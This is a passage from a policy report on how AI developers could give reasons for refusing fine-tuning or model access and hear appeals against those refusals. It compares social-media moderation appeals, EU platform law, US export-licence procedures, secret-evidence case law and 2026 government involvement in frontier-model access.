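Research on Reddit, where discussion groups have their own moderators, supports giving people reasons. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts, using regression models to compare users' behaviour after removals with and without explanations. Users who received explanations had lower odds of further removals. Explanations by human moderators were not significantly better at preventing further removals than explanations by bots.

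The study was observational, so the explanations may not have caused all of the difference. Moderators chose which removals to explain, and groups that explain more of them may also have clearer rules or more cooperative members. The result about bots is still encouraging for developers, because it suggests that an automatic message can be enough when the fault is simple. The study is less reassuring about impostors, because fewer removals on Reddit usually mean that a user has learned to follow the rules, while an applicant who passes vetting on the second attempt may have corrected a document or learned to hide their purpose.

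In a separate 2019 survey, Jhaver and other colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

Evidence that appeals make decisions seem fairer is weaker. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on contesting automated moderation, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms improved participants' ratings of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or of their own feeling of control.

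Many participants who wrote appeals objected to more than the decision itself. They complained about automation, inconsistent treatment, or the platform moderating that kind of content at all. A reviewer who can only check whether one decision followed the rules cannot settle these complaints. Similarly, if a firm believed a developer had refused it access to protect a competing product, having a second employee check its registration number would be unlikely to satisfy it.

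The experiment measured perceptions, not whether appeals correct mistakes. A developer may gain little goodwill from refused applicants by offering a good appeal process. The stronger reason to offer one is that it gets some honest applicants approved.

### From posts to fine-tuning applications

A developer of frontier models would have far fewer appeals than a social network, so its reviewers could spend hours on each one. But a reversal rate based on so few appeals is hard to interpret. If 8 of 20 appeals succeed in a year, the reversal rate is 40 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent. A sudden rise the next year might be due to chance.

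Mistakes about fine-tuning access also do more harm than mistakes about posts. If Facebook wrongly restores a post, it can remove the post again, although some people will have seen it. A developer can withdraw a fine-tuned model from its servers, but the customer may already have used the model to get dangerous instructions, which the developer cannot take back. A wrongly refused firm may lose a product or a contract while it waits for its appeal. If the GPT-5 appeal in the earlier example took 65 days, the Centre's average, it would end after Microsoft had withdrawn the model.

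Reviewers of fine-tuning appeals would have to keep the applicant's secrets as well as the developer's. The photographer wanted the public to see the picture, so showing it to a reviewer did no harm. But the contract company's application might include its clients' agreements and its plans for a new product. The company would want to know who could read them, for how long, and whether any reviewer also worked for a competitor. A reviewer could often work from less material, such as a description of the data and a small sample with the names removed.

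A content reviewer can inspect the disputed content, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. Appeals Centre Europe compares a post with the platform's published policy and decides whether they match. A refusal on grounds of risk is a prediction, so a second reviewer can check little more than whether the evidence is accurate and whether the developer applied its criteria consistently. Even consistency is hard to judge if the developer has published no criteria. Content appeals are therefore a good model for disputes over documents, identity and fixed rules, but a poor one for disputes over a reviewer's suspicion about a laboratory's purpose.

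### Whether EU platform law reaches fine-tuning

The Digital Services Act might cover part of a fine-tuning service. Article 17 applies to companies that store information at a user's request, and a developer stores its customers' training files. If the developer suspended a customer because a file broke its terms, the customer could argue that the Act required a statement of reasons. The developer could reply that it sells training and stores files only incidentally.

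A refused applicant has a much weaker argument. The developer usually has not stored training data for the applicant, and Article 17 covers the suspension or termination of a service, not a refusal to start one. The complaint and dispute rights in Articles 20 and 21 are even less likely to apply, because they cover only platforms that spread users' content to the public, and training files normally stay private. The rules better fit OpenAI's appeal process for creators of custom GPTs, because that process concerns permission to share something with other people.

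Article 30, which deals with online marketplaces, is closer to a refused applicant's situation. Before a business can sell to consumers through a marketplace, the operator must collect the business's identity document, payment details, any registration number and a promise to sell only lawful goods or services. The operator must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and ask the seller to correct anything that appears wrong. If the operator refuses to admit the seller under these rules, the seller can use the same complaint and dispute procedures as a user whose post a platform has removed.

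Although Article 30 does not apply to fine-tuning, it shows that lawmakers have been willing to let a business appeal against a private company that has never accepted it as a customer. The right covers checks of identity and paperwork, so a similar rule for AI developers would help a firm refused because the developer misread its registration number more than one refused because its project looked dangerous.

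The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 requires a platform that restricts or drops a business to give it reasons and a complaint procedure. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, explains that the regulation applies only to platforms that help businesses deal directly with consumers and have contracts with both. A company that pays a developer to train a model is simply buying a service, so the regulation almost certainly does not cover it.

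The regulation may not last in any case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of it, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made much of it redundant. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 12 October that the proposal had not reached final negotiations. National governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* described the Council as heading into those negotiations. Göhsl adds that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, borrows some of its definitions from the regulation, so lawmakers would have to replace those before a repeal could work properly.

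### Who should hear the appeal

A developer has no legal duty to use a particular kind of reviewer, so it could choose a second employee, an outside panel or a body shared with other developers.

| Reviewer | Cost | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second employee | A few staff hours for each appeal | From the first reviewer, but not from the company | Full, with little added risk of a leak |
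| Outside panel | Fees, security checks and preparation of files | Depends on who appoints and pays the members | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Shared industry body | High fixed cost, divided among developers | From any one developer, but not from the industry | Hardest to arrange, because rivals help to run it |

Having a second employee review the appeal is the cheapest option and can produce an answer within days. That employee should not report to the person who made the first decision. This is enough for a misread register or a false sanctions match, but not for the contract company's appeal if the developer sells a competing product, since both reviewers work for the company's competitor.

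An outside panel would be more credible in that case. If three members each spent three hours on a case at $200 an hour, each appeal would cost $1,800. If half of the 214 firms refused in the earlier example appealed, the 107 cases would cost about $193,000, excluding any security checks. The developer could reduce the bill by sending the panel only disputes over risk or unfair treatment. Paying several years of fees into a trust, as Meta does, would protect members from losing their income after an unpopular decision. Members could read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises without taking copies.

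The developer would also have to decide how far the panel's decisions bound it. The Digital Services Act gives every eligible user access to a dispute body but lets the platform ignore the result, while the Oversight Board can bind Meta but hears very few appeals. A developer could accept the panel's findings on facts and on whether it had followed its own criteria, but keep the final decision on whether access would be too dangerous. It could also publish how often it refused applicants whom the panel would have approved, without naming them, so that outsiders could judge whether appeals had any real effect.

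A shared body spreads its costs across developers but needs many cases to justify them. If five developers split an annual budget of $1.5 million equally, each would pay $300,000, more than the hypothetical panel charges for 107 appeals. Developers would also have to reveal their detection methods to an organisation that their rivals help to govern. This is conceivable, since Anthropic has shared technical indicators of fraud with other AI developers, but a full vetting file contains more than that. It also contains the applicant's plans, which could be useful to some of those developers. The body could reduce both risks by employing staff who work only for it and may not pass files to its members.

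Those costs would be easier to justify if developers shared a list of excluded applicants, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biological AI tools. A successful appeal to one developer would correct only that developer's decision and leave the entry in place for the others. A shared body could correct the entry and tell all the developers that had relied on it.

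## Export-licence review and refusals based on secret evidence

A developer can let an outside panel see how it detects fraud, but it cannot pass on classified intelligence from a government. That limit matters because the US government now takes part in some decisions about who may use frontier models. Governments have long used secret evidence to block exports, flights and business deals, and courts have sometimes made them explain more than they wanted to. Of these, export licensing is the most similar to vetting applicants for model access, because officials must judge in advance whether a buyer will misuse something that most buyers use harmlessly.

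### From application to final refusal

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether firms may export dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of controlled items with technical thresholds. For example, the list treats thermal cameras that record nine frames a second or fewer more leniently than faster ones, so a manufacturer can learn a good deal about how its cameras are controlled from its own data sheet. If it is still unsure, it can ask for an official classification, which BIS commits to providing within 14 calendar days. A similar service for fine-tuning would let a firm find out whether its project needed special approval before it prepared a full application.

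If the camera needs a licence, BIS can decide alone or consult the departments of Defense, State and Energy. When the departments disagree, the chair of a joint committee decides, and any department that objects can appeal. According to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the applicant may give the committee information in person during an open session.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
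| First check | BIS | 9 days |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 days |
| Disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | About 14 days |
| First escalation | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days to escalate, 11 to decide |
| Second escalation | A cabinet-level board | 5 days to escalate, 11 to decide |

These stages add up to 85 days, and BIS must settle every application or refer it to the President within 90 days. But the count can pause while the applicant answers questions or negotiates changes. If the form is faulty, BIS explains what to correct, and a new count begins when the applicant resubmits it.

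Before refusing a licence, BIS must send the manufacturer an intent-to-deny letter within five days of its negative decision. BIS's *Denial of license applications* requires the letter to give the legal basis, any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, and the name of an official to contact. The letter must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. For example, BIS might write that it was worried about the university's work for its country's navy, but would reconsider if the manufacturer supplied a slower camera.

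The manufacturer then has 20 days to reply, so if the letter is dated 1 March 2027, the reply is due by 21 March. Unless BIS tells the manufacturer by 15 April that it has changed the decision, the refusal becomes final without another letter, and the manufacturer has until 30 May to appeal. The appeal is decided within BIS, by the Under Secretary who heads it, although De Mooy cites export controls as a field that already lets firms appeal to another government authority. The Under Secretary can hold an informal hearing but doesn't have to, and must decide within a "reasonable time".

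In the 2023 financial year BIS handled 37,943 export-licence applications, took 38 days on average and refused only about 2 percent, or roughly 760. It returned others without action, for instance because the item needed no licence. An exporter whose application is returned gets no intent-to-deny letter, because a return isn't a refusal. An agency could therefore avoid explaining its decisions by returning applications instead of refusing them.

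The deadlines did not prevent a backlog either. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at BIS, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. BIS does not have to approve an application that is still undecided after 90 days, and until it decides, the exporter has no refusal to challenge.

### Courts and the Entity List

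An exporter that loses its appeal can seldom win in court. Judges normally ask whether a US agency acted reasonably on the evidence before it, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from that review. An exporter can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, which is much harder to prove.

The same limits apply to foreign firms on the Entity List, a public list of parties to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. BIS usually gives a short reason when it adds a firm, but no advance warning. A listed firm can ask for removal by writing to a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. The committee can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a firm on the list. The firm cannot appeal to the Under Secretary.

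Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, sued after BIS listed it in 2020 over alleged forced labour. It argued that the law did not let BIS list firms for human-rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that Esquel was unlikely to win and refused to suspend the listing. The phone maker Xiaomi had more success in 2021 when it challenged its place on a different list, kept by the Defense Department, because judges could review the evidence for the listing. That evidence consisted largely of an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence. A judge blocked the listing, and the department removed Xiaomi two months later. The evidence against Esquel may have been much stronger, but the court did not have to rule on it.

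### Answering evidence that one may not see

In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in or near airspace used by the US Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases, advised President Obama, who ordered Ralls to sell. The government did not show Ralls the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had taken property without due process and should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government could withhold the classified evidence, and the court did not question the President's judgement about national security.

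Ralls had a right to reply only because it already owned the projects. An applicant for an export licence has no existing right to export, just as an applicant for fine-tuning access has no existing right to be a customer. An existing customer that has paid to train a model is closer to Ralls's position.

*Latif v. Holder* (2014) went further in requiring the government to explain secret reasons. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents believed they were on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. When they complained, the government would not confirm or deny it. A federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government must tell people on the list that they are on it, give them reasons specific enough to answer, and let them submit evidence. The judge suggested that if the reasons were classified, the government could write an unclassified summary or show the full reasons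 to a lawyer with a security clearance. Officials changed the procedure in 2015. US citizens and permanent residents can now learn their status and ask for a summary of the reasons, but the government may withhold some or all of them on security grounds. An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019.

European courts have been stricter about the summary, or gist. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had held without trial. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, could see the secret evidence and argue for the suspect, but could not discuss it with the suspect afterwards. The court asked whether each suspect had learned enough to give the advocate useful instructions. The government accused several of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, which a suspect could answer with an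 alibi. Others had received only general allegations, and the court held that the procedure was unfair if these were all they had to answer.

Britain's highest court then applied this rule to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government could not rely on secret evidence unless it disclosed the gist, and it revoked some orders instead of disclosing more. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice similarly required Britain to tell a French-Algerian man the essence of the grounds for refusing him entry.

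The right to a gist of secret evidence weakens when less is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after relatives were arrested, and he claimed discrimination. Britain's Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a gist, partly because he was seeking compensation and his liberty was not at risk. A customer refused fine-tuning access would resemble Tariq more than the detainees, so even the European rule might not guarantee a gist if it applied to private companies.

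### Why these duties stop at the government

These duties do not apply to private companies. The US Constitution guarantees due process against federal and state governments, and BIS's rules bind BIS. European human-rights law also mainly governs states. Governments can imprison people and forbid them to trade with anyone, whereas a developer can refuse only its own service. Lawmakers would have to pass a law to impose similar duties on companies, as they have for lenders and online platforms.

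US courts make a narrow exception when a government is responsible for a company's decision. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients in private nursing homes sued because the homes had decided to move them to a lower level of care without proper notice or a hearing. Although the state regulated the homes and paid for most patients' care, the Supreme Court held that doctors and administrators had made the decisions, so the patients had no constitutional right to a hearing. The result would have been different if the state had coerced the homes, or encouraged them so strongly that the choice counted as its own. An applicant who thinks a government caused a developer's refusal would have to prove similar coercion or encouragement, usually without seeing what officials told the company.

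### Government decisions about frontier models

The US government's role in decisions about access to frontier models grew quickly in 2026. The known decisions concerned who could use a model, and none concerned fine-tuning.

The formal basis is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's ability to attack computer systems makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no right enforceable against the government.

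Customers therefore cannot use the order to demand access criteria or reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which has powers under a published law to demand information and evaluate models.

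On 12 June the government went beyond voluntary review and issued an export-control directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to ensure compliance. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had provided only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic thought other public models could do what a demonstration of the bypass had shown.

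BIS normally gives an exporter an explanation before refusing a licence, but Anthropic had to work out the reason after losing the right to serve its customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department most likely used its power to "inform" a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but never one this broad. In principle, Anthropic could have applied for licences and received an intent-to-deny letter if BIS planned to refuse them. Applying was hardly practical for a model with hundreds of millions of users, so the company negotiated.

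Two weeks later the Commerce Department let some customers back. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex. These appear to be the roughly 100 approved organisations whose unpublished selection criteria De Mooy criticises. The annex covered only Mythos 5. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's invitation-only programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A firm that Anthropic had approved but the government had left out had no published rule to check itself against.

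The annex lost its legal purpose on 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models in a letter quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers had been without it for 19 days, slightly less than the 20 days BIS gives an exporter to answer an intent-to-deny letter.

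No published order restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a stronger role, in which the government had to clear customers first. About 20 organisations took part, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types.

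The model went on general release on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a source had said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI could therefore have told an organisation left out of the preview that the government wanted a small group, while the government could have told it that OpenAI had made the choice.

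The government also helps review individual applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier for security testers, but Anthropic does not name the agency or say whether officials can veto an application. The tier allows up to 25 users per organisation, so a refusal could affect a whole team that tests power grids or flight systems.

### The records lawsuit

The government finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models by 1 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that three days later officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but had no plans to publish it. More than 25 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked for it to be published.

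The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best argument for keeping the rules secret, that a published framework would show adversaries what the government checks. It also gives the obvious answer, that officials could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without publishing the tests.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce its request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part. In mid-September it narrowed the request to the documents that identify trusted partners. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which customers get access.

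The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding all of them in full, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, which the government withheld as the document on its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and one Commerce Department letter, sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model.

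The government says it is withholding the 28 records for national security reasons and that the names came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers proposed customers and officials then cleared them. The dates also show that clearances continued for more than two months after the White House official said that companies needed no permission. By early November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. Even if Protect Democracy obtains the names, it may not learn why officials left any firms out, because an approval letter need not mention them.

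### Who should give the reasons

When a developer and a government decide together, an applicant may get reasons from neither. The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap between SCHUFA and the banks that used its credit scores, but no US rule does so for AI access. Whoever stopped the application should explain why, and the developer should tell the applicant who that was.

| Situation | Who should explain |
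|---|---|
| A government order forbids the developer to supply the customer | The government |
| The developer proposes a customer and officials object | The government, through the developer if necessary |
| The developer never proposes the customer | The developer |
| Officials advise and the developer makes up its own mind | The developer, with a gist of the advice if officials permit it |

Under the present rules, an applicant refused Specialized Access could ask Anthropic for reasons, but Anthropic has not promised to give any. A constitutional claim against the government would require the applicant to show that officials had in effect made the decision and that the applicant had lost something the law protects, such as property. A customer cut off in June might have argued that the government had interfered with a contract the customer had already paid for. The order made the government's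 responsibility clear, but access returned in 19 days, so few customers would have found a lawsuit worthwhile.

The developer could also tell the applicant only that "a government objected". That reveals little in a programme that openly involves officials, but in an ordinary fine-tuning programme it might alert an impostor to an investigation, as disclosing a suspicious-activity report would. In that case, the developer would need the officials' permission to give this reason, or would have to base the refusal on its own evidence that it could disclose.

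### What a developer could borrow from export licensing

A developer could easily adopt the intent-to-deny letter. Before refusing the contract company, it could send the company a proposed decision with reasons and allow 20 days for a reply. The company could then explain its trading name without losing its place in the queue or having a refusal on its record. This would let many simple mistakes be corrected without an appeal.

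Giving reasons before a refusal also makes probing cheaper. In the earlier example, an impostor who learned the specific reason had to spend $2,000 on another identity before trying again. An impostor who learns the reason while the application is still open can correct the fault without buying another identity. The developer could limit this by accepting only evidence about the application as submitted, such as proof that two company names belong to the same firm, and treating a new purpose or new directors as a fresh application.

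BIS's deadlines would be too slow for fine-tuning. An exporter may have to wait 45 days for a refusal to become final and then has another 45 to appeal. A developer might withdraw a model in that time. Giving the applicant ten days to reply and the developer ten to decide would suit a typical application better. In an emergency, such as when there is evidence that a customer is misusing a tuned model, the developer should be able to suspend access first and hear the customer's answer afterwards.

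Using several reviewers could reduce both false refusals and false approvals, but only if the developer combines their opinions sensibly. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 percent of honest applicants and correctly refuses 70 percent of impostors, and that their mistakes are independent. The expected results for the pool of 980 honest applicants and 20 impostors are as follows.

| Rule | Honest applicants refused | Impostors approved |
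|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 98 | 6 |
| Either of two reviewers can refuse | 186 | 2 |
| Both reviewers must agree to refuse | 10 | 10 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 27 | 4 |

Giving each reviewer a veto nearly doubles the false refusals. The committee that removes firms from the Entity List works similarly, since each department can block a removal. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer, a simple version of BIS's escalation, produces fewer errors of both kinds than using a single reviewer. About 185 of the 1,000 cases would need a third opinion. The gain shrinks if all the reviewers read the same file with little information and make the same mistake, so a developer would do better to pair a fraud specialist with someone who understands the applicant's field than to use two people with the same training.

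A gist is most useful for the refusals that developers find hardest to explain. The European test, which asks whether an honest person could answer the gist, suits these refusals well. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A gist that said only "links to China" would leave such a company guessing whether the problem was its shareholders, suppliers or staff. If the gist were "the ownership of one of your main suppliers", the company could send a contract or offer to change supplier, and officials would not have to reveal how they learned of the connection.

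For the toxicology laboratory, the gist might be that a prospective user's previous employment concerned the developer. If six people were to use the model, the laboratory could send work histories and references for all six. An impostor would learn that the developer checks past employers, which it could have guessed, but not which record caused the concern.

Sometimes even a gist of the secret evidence would reveal too much. A British court can then stop the government from relying on that evidence, but a developer could not safely approve a suspected impostor just because it could not explain its suspicion. An independent reviewer would provide some check if they could read the whole file and then question the applicant. Special advocates generally need permission to ask such questions once they have seen the secret evidence.

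If the file includes classified intelligence, a developer cannot appoint such a reviewer on its own, because in the United States only the government can grant security clearances. Officials would have to supply a reviewer, preferably from an agency not involved in the original objection, or sponsor a clearance for an outsider. Until then, the developer could offer the laboratory a narrower project, such as tuning a model to summarise published safety data, using only files the developer had inspected.
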